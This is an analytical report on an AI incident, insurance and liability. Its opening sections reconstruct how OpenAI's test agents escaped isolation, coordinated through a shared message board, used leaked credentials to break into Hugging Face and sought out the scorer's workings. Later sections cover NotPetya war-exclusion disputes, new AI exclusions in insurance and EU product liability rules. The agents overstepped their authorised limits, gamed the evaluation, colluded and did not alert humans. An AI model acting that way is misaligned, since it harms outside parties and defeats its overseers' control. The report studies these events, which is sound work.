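OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, saying that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

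The two companies' accounts seemed to conflict because they described different steps of the same intrusion. OpenAI wrote about stolen credentials, while Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset. The agents had used leaked credentials to upload that dataset. When two accounts of an intrusion differ, investigators should check whether they describe different steps before concluding that there were two intrusions.

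Some early claims about the agents' state of mind went beyond the evidence. One appeared in the headline of a news report by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. A week later, Forlini suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, observed that the agents had made every destructive request to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result, and concluded that they weren't trying to break things. The log supports that conclusion, but an agent can be careful and still know that it has no right to be there. Only the agents' reasoning could show what they had recognised, and nobody outside OpenAI had read it yet.

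### What a different reading of the June alert would have changed

Three weeks earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced a network scan to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and passing messages through the software store. They let the test continue. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may be why the scan did not alarm them.

Stopping that test would probably have prevented the outage of 4 July, which heavy agent activity caused, but not necessarily the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents responsible for the break-in started on or after 7 July and got out through a different flaw in the store.

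The more important mistake was to treat the events as a series of security holes. After the outage, OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt the store, much as a company might after an outsider broke in. Nobody in charge of the response asked why agents kept looking for a way out. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

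If OpenAI had instead interpreted the June alert as model misbehaviour, it would have had a reason to keep the tests closed until it had isolated the agents from each other and from the store. That would probably have prevented the intrusion. Even if the intrusion had still happened, OpenAI would have had good reason to check its own agents on 16 July, when it read that unknown agents had attacked Hugging Face.

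Earlier signs had also appeared in late May, when an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 26 May agents also used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

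### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, explained the motive in their report of 26 August. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. They didn't intend to set impossible tasks, but it is hard to know in advance whether a flaw is usable.

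The investigators' account runs as follows:

1. *Agents got stuck.* OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass and noticed one another's activity in the software store.
2. *They began to cooperate.* One agent used the names of folders in the store to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
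3. *They worked out the flags.* Within hours the agents could calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.
4. *They worried about the scorer.* They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.
5. *They turned to Hugging Face.* One agent found a restricted dataset there with records of another model's test runs, and asked the others for credentials. The agents hoped that such material would show how the scorer worked. About 700 took part in the attack.

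OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and classify their motives. An agent could have several motives. By their labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier runs. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or earlier runs for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they noted that the two motives were often hard to separate. The finding that most agents were interested in the scorer is therefore more reliable than the exact split between main motives.

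This differs from OpenAI's first account and from Hugging Face's inference, both of which centred on stealing answers. Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished the two motives from its log, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would download the same files. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have the answers and want to know how a scorer will judge them.

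The transcripts are also evidence against confusion as the main explanation. Wijk and colleagues examined a sample and found that agents often recognised that their actions were outside the task. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack joined it. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

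### OpenAI's explanation and its own set-up

OpenAI identified four causes in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. Its figures support the role of impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

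That figure may exaggerate the effect of impossibility itself, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't keeps working and has more time to discover the board. OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. Running the same test without the unsolved tasks would help separate these effects, but neither report describes such an experiment.

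OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one training run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it and earned a reward. Over a run that contributed to the main model, such probing became more common, and agents that were supposed to work alone shared data more often. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's own review because the terms of the outside investigation excluded training.

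The test set-up also contributed. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents ran without the usual system prompt, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning text did not cover these tests. Many agents shared one software store, which could itself reach the internet.

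After the incident, OpenAI ran a counterfactual test in which models with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. This is good evidence that the set-up mattered, but OpenAI does not say which models it tested. It had shut down the main model by 25 July, so the result may not apply to that model. As Forlini noted, OpenAI has also not published the prompt the agents received, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the agents were told to stay within bounds. Wijk and colleagues report only that the instructions restricted agents to the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

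Much of what went wrong in July had happened before. Agents had been exchanging messages through the store since 12 May and reaching the internet through it since 26 May, and Transluce separately found OpenAI's agents attacking other public websites in May and June. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which may be true of the exact combination.

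### Attack, malfunction or misuse

Each affected party can describe the same events differently:

| Whose system | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers | Agents without permission broke in and copied data | Attack |
| The Modal customer's program | The agents took it over and used it as a base | Attack |
| OpenAI's test | Models knowingly went out of bounds, and a weak set-up let them | Malfunction |

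"Attack" is an imperfect label for the first two, because it normally implies a person who wanted to get in. It is still the useful label for the victims. Whether or not a person had sent the agents, Hugging Face had to shut them out, replace its credentials and look for stolen data.

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a student, released that program as an experiment in 1988, and it disabled thousands of computers. One difference is intent. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

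Misuse also covers harm that an operator knowingly risked, so Delangue's belief that there was no malice does not rule it out. For the incident to count as misuse, somebody at OpenAI would have had to recognise a serious and unjustified risk to outsiders and let the tests continue. The published record shows that staff knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access, but not that anyone foresaw an attack on another company. OpenAI has not said when it learned that agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May. If the people who restarted the tests on 7 July already knew, their decision would look much closer to recklessness. The evidence so far supports malfunction better than misuse.

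Even a single run can fit more than one class. One agent recognised that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. From the first agent's perspective, this resembles a prompt injection, because an instruction from a party without authority changed what it did. But the instruction came from another of OpenAI's test agents, so for OpenAI it was part of the same malfunction.

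### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Hugging Face would still have had a good deal of evidence. Its log showed automated agents at work, the datasets they opened pointed to tests of hacking ability, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's software store. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face had also rejected some of the agents as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Its records could therefore have led it to OpenAI's network.

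Hugging Face could not have determined from this evidence who was in control at OpenAI. An outsider might have broken into OpenAI and used its server as cover, or an employee might have ordered the theft of test material. The agents had also copied four private code repositories, which would fit ordinary industrial espionage. Hugging Face could have said with high confidence that agents had broken in without permission, and with medium confidence that the traffic came through OpenAI and that the agents wanted test material. It would have had little basis for saying whether anyone had ordered the break-in.

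The incident would probably have remained classified as an attack by an unknown party, and suspicion could easily have fallen on the wrong party. Schneier thought that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face would have needed the agents' prompts and transcripts to establish that nobody had ordered the intrusion. OpenAI held both, and without its cooperation Hugging Face would have had to get them through the police or a court.

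## NotPetya, war exclusions and insurance for AI losses

A company that can't show who broke into its systems may also have trouble getting its insurer to pay. Many policies contain a *war exclusion*, which denies cover for losses from war or hostile acts by states, so suspicion that a foreign government was responsible can put a whole claim in doubt. The best-known disputes over applying these exclusions to cyberattacks concern NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017. NotPetya didn't involve AI, but insurers have since rewritten their cyber policies and are now rewriting other policies to deal with AI.

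### Malware disguised as ransomware

NotPetya entered companies through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government. Attackers had broken into the developer's systems and put the malware into M.E.Doc's updates. NotPetya encrypted files, left the computer unusable and displayed a ransom demand. It looked like the ransomware that criminals use for extortion, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid.

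NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, according to the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). In Russia, it infected the oil producer Rosneft. At Merck, an American drug company, it infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total.

Merck told its insurers about its NotPetya losses in July 2017. In February 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia officially blamed Russia for the attack (Garrie and Rosen, 2019). Russia denied responsibility. The insurers first raised the war exclusion the following month. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other attacks.

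### Merck v. Ace American

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover every cause of loss that they don't exclude. Together they insured up to $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million, and they expressly treated the corruption of computer data as physical damage. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Many insurers settled, and by the time of the appeal eight remained, with $699,475,000 in dispute.

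The exclusion applied to loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces, or an agent of either. The insurers therefore had to show that NotPetya was hostile or warlike and that a state was behind it.

The insurers' evidence of Russian involvement came from Kroll, a consultancy, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had "very likely" organised the attack. If a court had accepted that conclusion, it would probably have met the civil standard of more likely than not. Merck disputed it, but neither the trial court nor the appeal court decided the point, because both ruled against the insurers on the meaning of "hostile".

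The insurers admitted that "warlike" might not fit. They argued that "hostile" covered any act by a government that showed ill will or a desire to harm. The Appellate Division rejected this in three steps:

1. *Burden of proof.* Once a customer shows that a loss falls within a policy, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the customer's favour.
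2. *Plain meaning.* Read this way, the exclusion requires military action, and a government's ill will is not enough. NotPetya had struck a civilian accounting firm and its civilian customers.
3. *History.* Courts had never applied similar exclusions outside a clear war or concerted military action.

In the older cases, a loss had to be closely connected to fighting for a war exclusion to apply. During the Vietnam War, a flare from an unidentified aircraft drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it. The insurer did not have to pay, since the flare obviously came from a military operation. In another case, two ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation. The court held that the collision was not a war loss, even though the ships were sailing together only because of the war.

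The Appellate Division said its conclusion would be the same whether a private group or a government had launched NotPetya, which made the evidence about Russia irrelevant. In 2019, Garrie and Rosen had instead expected the main question to be whether a state was responsible, and thought it would be difficult to argue that NotPetya wasn't hostile. An investigator working for an insurer should therefore find out what the policy requires before spending months on attribution.

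The opinion is weakest where it describes NotPetya as a non-military attack wholly outside any armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, and prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack. The court looked mainly at the victims, who were civilians, but the exclusion depended on who carried out the attack. The trial judge made a stronger argument, which was that the insurers knew cyberattacks by states were becoming more common and had left the old wording in place.

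In July 2023 the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The parties settled on 3 January 2024, just before the hearing, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

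### Mondelez v. Zurich

The food company Mondelez said NotPetya permanently disabled 1,700 of its servers and about 24,000 laptops. Its property policy with Zurich expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

Zurich still refused to pay in June 2018, citing only the war exclusion. According to Mondelez's complaint, which Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance* summarises, Zurich withdrew the refusal in July and raised new defences in October. ITPro's *NotPetya victim sues its insurance company* reports that Zurich also promised a $10 million interim payment and later refused to make it.

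The Mondelez exclusion described hostile or warlike action in almost the same words as Merck's, but it required a looser causal link. Merck's applied to loss "caused by" such action, while Mondelez's, reproduced in Masters (2022), applied to loss "directly or indirectly" caused by it, whatever other causes contributed. That wording would give an insurer a better answer to the convoy case, in which war was only a remote cause. The insurer would still have to prove that the action was hostile or warlike. Mondelez argued that this meant something armed and physical, according to AM Best's *Zurich 'War Exclusion' Lawsuit Remains in Limbo* (2022).

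The case went to trial in Illinois in October 2022. The parties settled on October 27, the day the two-week trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). Zurich told The Record only that "the parties have mutually resolved the matter."

The two settlements left most of the important questions open. The New Jersey ruling probably still stands, as the lawyer Peter Halprin said in Haynes Boone's *Halprin in HealthcareInfoSecurity* (2024), but it comes from an intermediate court in one state. That court declined to say which cyberattacks the old wording might exclude, so an attack on an arms manufacturer during an open war could turn out differently. No court decided whether Russia was responsible for NotPetya, or how much evidence an insurer would need to prove it. No court ruled on Mondelez's broader wording either.

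### The new clauses at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large or unusual risks. In August 2022 it told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting on 31 March 2023. The requirement didn't apply to property policies like Merck's.

Lloyd's was worried about many customers claiming at once. Rachel Turk, its chief underwriting officer, explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) that a state may design an attack to disrupt another state, which could cause failures across an economy. She acknowledged that not all state-backed attacks pose this risk, and that other events can. According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some syndicates thought the restrictions made them uncompetitive because insurers elsewhere didn't have to follow them.

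Lloyd's does not dictate the wording. Many syndicates use model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body. A common misconception, S&P Global reported, was that these clauses exclude all cyber activity by states, when only one of them does. Turk's bulletin sorts the clauses on the market into seven types, of which these four show the main choices:

| Type | State attack outside a war | State attack as part of a war | Rule for new policies from 2025 |
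|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| 2 | Excluded if it severely impairs a state | Excluded | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, but covered outside the impaired state | Excluded | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3 | Covered outside the warring states | Not allowed |

### How the clauses settle who did it

The Association's first model clauses date from November 2021. *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* set out attribution in stages. The main factor, though not the only one, was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long, stayed silent or said it couldn't tell, the insurer had to prove attribution with whatever other evidence was available.

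This could have left a customer without payment for months while a foreign ministry reached a decision. The Association replaced the clauses in January 2023. The new versions dropped both the freeze on payment and the priority given to government attribution, as Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023) explained.

The replacement, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, is a type 3 clause, and Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) described it as the most commonly used. It works as follows:

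1. *Identify a cyber operation.* Somebody must have used a computer to disrupt a system, or to copy, remove or destroy information. That person must have been part of a state, or have acted at its direction or under its control. Patriotic hackers who act on their own don't count.
2. *Weigh the evidence of attribution.* The insurer and the customer consider the "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them. It may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computer is.
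3. *Check the setting or the severity.* The exclusion applies if the operation was part of a war or the immediate preparation for one. It also applies if the operation did major harm to a state's security, or to its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking or health care.
4. *Check the location.* If the exclusion applies only because of the severity, the insurer still covers computers outside the country that suffered the harm.

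The insurer always bears the burden of proof. If no government names a culprit, the insurer has to prove a state's involvement from other evidence, such as a consultant's report, or the exclusion doesn't apply. The customer therefore benefits more from official silence than under the 2021 version. The clause doesn't specify how much weight a government's statement deserves or what to do when two governments disagree. Those gaps matter because governments often publish little of their evidence and may have political reasons to blame a rival or say nothing.

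Munich Re's version, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), directs attention to the government of the state that suffered the major harm, which may not be the state where the customer's computers are. The Association also publishes versions that leave out attribution. According to its bulletin *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023), an insurer that wants to use these versions must show Lloyd's that it has another way to settle attribution, or explain why it doesn't need one.

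Under the 2023 clause, how much an insurer would have to pay for NotPetya depends on what it could prove about the attack. Suppose Merck had bought a cyber policy containing the clause, and the insurer could prove that Russia was responsible. NotPetya disrupted Ukrainian banks, ministries and electricity companies, so Ukraine would probably count as a state that suffered major harm. The insurer could refuse to pay for Merck's computers in Ukraine but would have to pay for those in New Jersey. If the insurer could also prove that Russia released NotPetya as part of its armed conflict with Ukraine, it could refuse to pay for any of them, because the exception for computers elsewhere doesn't apply to attacks that are part of a war. A type 4 clause would have covered the New Jersey computers even then, but syndicates can no longer use one.

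The choice of clause would also matter for the espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude Code. Stealing data counts as a cyber operation under the 2023 definition, but the thefts that Anthropic described did not cripple a country, so the most common clause would not remove a victim's cover. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the strictest of the Association's clauses, excludes every cyber operation, regardless of size. An insurer using it would need to prove that a state was behind the theft. Anthropic attributed the campaign to China without publishing evidence, so its attribution would be a poor basis for that proof.

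### One payment, several policies

Until recently most insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers handled AI losses under the ordinary terms. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still silent and unpriced.

Four kinds of cover are most likely to matter. *Cyber insurance* pays for data breaches and outages. It usually requires a breach of security, although some policies also cover system failures. *Professional liability*, or errors and omissions cover, pays when a customer claims that a firm did its work badly. *General liability* pays for accidental injury to other people or damage to their property, and for some other harms, such as libel. *Crime insurance* pays for theft by employees and certain frauds by outsiders.

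Suppose an accounting firm's agent sends $400,000 of a client's money to a stranger:

| What happened | Class | Most likely cover | How the insurer might resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee told the agent to send the money | Misuse | Crime | The policy protects only the firm's own money |
| An invoice contained a planted instruction | Attack | Crime or cyber | The firm's own agent made the payment, so nobody broke in |
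| The agent confused two account numbers | Malfunction | Professional liability | The policy excludes losses from AI |

The planted instruction could lead to the hardest dispute. American courts have disagreed about whether insurance covers payments that fraudsters trick employees into making. In *Medidata v. Federal* (2018), one federal appeals court made an insurer pay after fake emails led staff to wire about $4.8 million to thieves. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another let the insurer refuse, because a fraudulent email was only one step towards payments that the company had authorised itself. An insurer could make the same argument when a planted instruction deceives a program instead of an employee.

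If the agent confuses two account numbers and the money belongs to the firm, perhaps no policy pays. No client can sue the firm, so professional liability cover doesn't apply. Crime and cyber cover probably don't apply either, because nobody stole the money or breached the firm's security. General liability covers only harm to others. A firm whose agent deletes the firm's own database could be in the same position unless its cyber policy covers system failures. If the agent deleted a customer's data, general liability wouldn't cover that loss either, because the standard American form doesn't count electronic data as property.

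General liability cover also depends on whether the harm was an accident. Law360's *Insurers Needn't Cover Retailer In 'Ghost Gun' Sale Suit* reports that a court in a New York case held that two insurers didn't have to defend a shop that sold kits for making untraceable guns, because the people suing it had not alleged an accident. In a case closer to AI, a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers don't have to pay its defence costs in lawsuits over the design of its products (Recamara, 2026, *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*). An AI developer could face the same problem if an injured person claims that it deliberately designed a chatbot to be hard to stop using. The person suing chooses what to allege, so the insurer may avoid paying for a defence before anyone has established what the system did.

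Under an ordinary policy, the cause of a libel can determine whether the insurer pays. General liability policies usually cover libel, but not statements that the customer knew to be false. Suppose the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had belonged to a company, and its article had contained false accusations. If the agent wrote the article unprompted, the insurer would probably have to pay. If an employee ordered it, knowing the accusations were false, the insurer could refuse. As in Shambaugh's case, telling the two apart would probably require the agent's transcripts.

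### Exclusions for generative AI

That question disappears if the policy contains one of the new AI exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three of them. Insurers may add them or not. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes their scope:

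- *CG 40 47* excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel.
- *CG 40 48* excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- *CG 35 08* excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and finished work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Form CG 40 48, from the Insurance Services Office (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". The exclusion applies regardless of who caused the harm or why. It would apply to harm from an article that an employee ordered, one that the agent wrote unprompted, or one that the agent wrote on a hacker's instruction.

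The same set of new forms included an updated war exclusion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). The office revised its wording on war and AI together, before any leading court case about AI.

The definition will still cause arguments. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera system that passes a run of defective products before anyone notices, which could lead to thousands of identical claims. The manufacturer could argue that a system that only sorts products into good and bad isn't generative AI, and the insurer could answer that "pass" is a response. The definition also mentions code, so if a programmer used AI to write software for a lift that later injured somebody, the insurer might claim that the injury arose out of generative AI even though the lift contained none.

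The scope of "arising out of" therefore matters. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. Customers can't rely on the Merck ruling to prevent this, because the New Jersey court insisted on plain and specific wording and cited with approval an earlier case in which the words "arising out of" clearly ruled out a claim. The AI exclusions also name the technology they are meant for, unlike the old phrase insurers relied on over NotPetya, which failed because it didn't fit a new kind of event.

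Some insurers have gone further. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of pension plans. Jones Day (2026) quotes its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That seems to include an ordinary spam filter. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Because the exclusion covers "alleged" use, an accusation might be enough to trigger it. Dubose and Van Houten represent policyholders, but their reading seems sound.

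It isn't clear how many companies these exclusions affect. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, but that count may not match the number of policies. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication. Insurers have a reason not to add the exclusions, because a customer that uses AI throughout its business may switch to a competitor.

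In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading court ruling yet showed how courts would interpret the exclusions. She expected the first big disputes to concern policies for directors and professionals, since many lawsuits about AI accuse companies of misleading their shareholders.

### Policies written for AI

Few companies have bought replacement cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk information to insurers, told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that most companies have no AI-specific policy and that many have lost cover anyway. Rosanes found no replacement for the excluded cover among *admitted* products, which are sold by state-licensed insurers on terms the state supervises.

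Some specialist policies cover AI that performs worse than promised. Munich Re has sold them to companies since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a similar policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's. These policies can base a payout on a measurement, such as whether a chatbot's error rate has risen above an agreed level, so the customer may be able to claim without proving why the system got worse. This works less well for a single disaster, such as a deleted database, because one bad decision barely changes an error rate.

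Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they share data and agree on definitions. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so some optimism is to be expected. Trout and colleagues also warn that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these providers. A customer would then need to know whether the model or the customer's own set-up had failed, which can be impossible to establish without the provider's help.

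### Where the comparison with war exclusions fails

Everyone agreed that a person had written and released the NotPetya malware. The disputes were about who had done so and in what capacity. After an AI incident, the parties may disagree about whether anyone did anything wrong.

How an incident is classified can decide whether a loss is covered at all, before any exclusion is considered. One part of Merck's policies paid for computer failures only if they resulted from "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED". If Hugging Face had held a policy with that condition, the requirement would have seemed easy to meet while the intruder was unknown. Once OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, an insurer could have argued that there was no malicious act, because such an act requires a person who means harm. Hugging Face could have answered that the agents knew they were breaking in.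 No court has decided whether a program can commit a malicious act.

The comparison works better for telling attack from misuse, because both involve a person and the difference is that person's authority. An insurer deciding whether hackers worked for a state has to find out who gave them orders. Similarly, it has to find out what xAI allowed the employee who changed Grok's prompt to do before deciding whether that employee counts as an insider or an intruder. Access records and witnesses can help with both.

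When the cause remains uncertain, the result depends on who has to prove what. Take the earlier invented case with a 45% chance of malfunction, 35% of attack and 20% of misuse, and apply some simplified policies to it:

| Policy | What has to be proved, and by whom | Probability | Does the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks, with no AI exclusion | The customer proves the loss | Certain | Yes |
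| All risks, except malfunctions | The insurer proves a malfunction | 45% | Yes |
| Malicious acts by anyone | The customer proves an attack or misuse | 55% | Yes |
| Attacks by outsiders | The customer proves an attack | 35% | No |
| All risks, except losses arising out of generative AI | The insurer proves that AI was involved | Near certain | No |

The evidence is the same in every row, so a company that knows its agents' logs are poor would do best with an all-risks policy, under which the insurer bears an unexplained loss. The new exclusions in the last row are so effective because the insurer only needs to show that the incident arose out of generative AI, without explaining what happened.

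It can be unclear whether a person or an AI agent caused a loss, as it was when a Swedish broadcaster lost the footage of its reality show. If a production company lost a client's footage in the same way, and its professional liability policy excluded AI, the company would have a strong financial reason to blame a person, and the insurer would have an equally strong reason to blame the agent. An investigator should be wary of either party's account until they know which command deleted the footage and which account issued it.

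AI incidents also differ from NotPetya in who holds the evidence. NotPetya left copies of itself on thousands of machines, so security companies and several governments could study it independently. Governments will rarely have a reason to investigate why one company's AI agent paid the wrong account, and the best records may belong to a model provider that could be liable for the loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would produce better evidence, but if an insurer made the report a strict condition, a customer whose provider refused to share its logs could lose a valid claim. Companies can reduce that risk by securing a right to the relevant logs in their contract with the provider.

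## Product liability when misuse, defect and attack are all alleged

An insurer that pays for a loss can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused it, while a victim without insurance has to sue on their own. Either may sue under *product liability*, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The victim typically blames a defect, the manufacturer blames the user or an outside attacker, and more than one of these explanations can be right.

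### Four things to prove

A claimant normally has to prove four things:

- *Product:* the thing that did the harm counts as a product. Courts have long disagreed about whether software does.
- *Defect:* it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. American courts look for an error in manufacture, a flaw in the design or a missing warning.
- *Causation:* the defect caused the harm.
- *Damage:* the claimant suffered a kind of loss that this area of law compensates.

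Lawyers call product liability "strict" because the claimant usually doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective.

Manufacturers can raise misuse as a defence. Lawyers use the word more broadly than this report does, for any use the manufacturer didn't intend, whether or not the user meant harm. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is misuse in this sense, but a chair maker should expect it and can't use it as an excuse. In California, a manufacturer can escape liability completely only by proving that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee and was the sole cause of the harm.

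A malfunction can be evidence of a defect. If a new bottle explodes in someone's hand, a court can infer that it was defective without knowing what was wrong with the glass. This inference is weaker for an AI agent, because the fault may lie in a setup that someone else chose. After Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database, for example, the developer of the underlying model could have blamed Replit for letting development work reach live data.

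An attack is an *intervening cause*, an act by someone else that comes between the manufacturer's work and the harm. An attack can relieve the manufacturer of liability, but not if a safe product would have resisted it. The maker of a front-door lock that opens with any key can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. An investigator who finds a planted instruction should therefore also ask whether the agent should have ignored it.

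### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. An AI system released earlier could probably come under the new rules after a major update, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

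A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. A developer would therefore gain little by showing that nobody told its model to break a rule.

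The European Union's product liability directive also helps claimants get evidence, because the manufacturer often holds the best records. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so someone who sues only the company that sold an AI agent may have no right under it to the model developer's logs, which is a reason to sue both.

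Claimants still have to prove defect, causation and damage, but in some situations the court must presume part of the case unless the defendant disproves it:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
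| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

A product without legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule. This should give manufacturers a stronger reason to keep records once the AI Act's logging duties begin.

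The presumption for complex cases will probably matter most for AI. A claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works internally. The directive doesn't give a percentage for "likely", but its recitals contrast the word with national standards that often require a high degree of probability.

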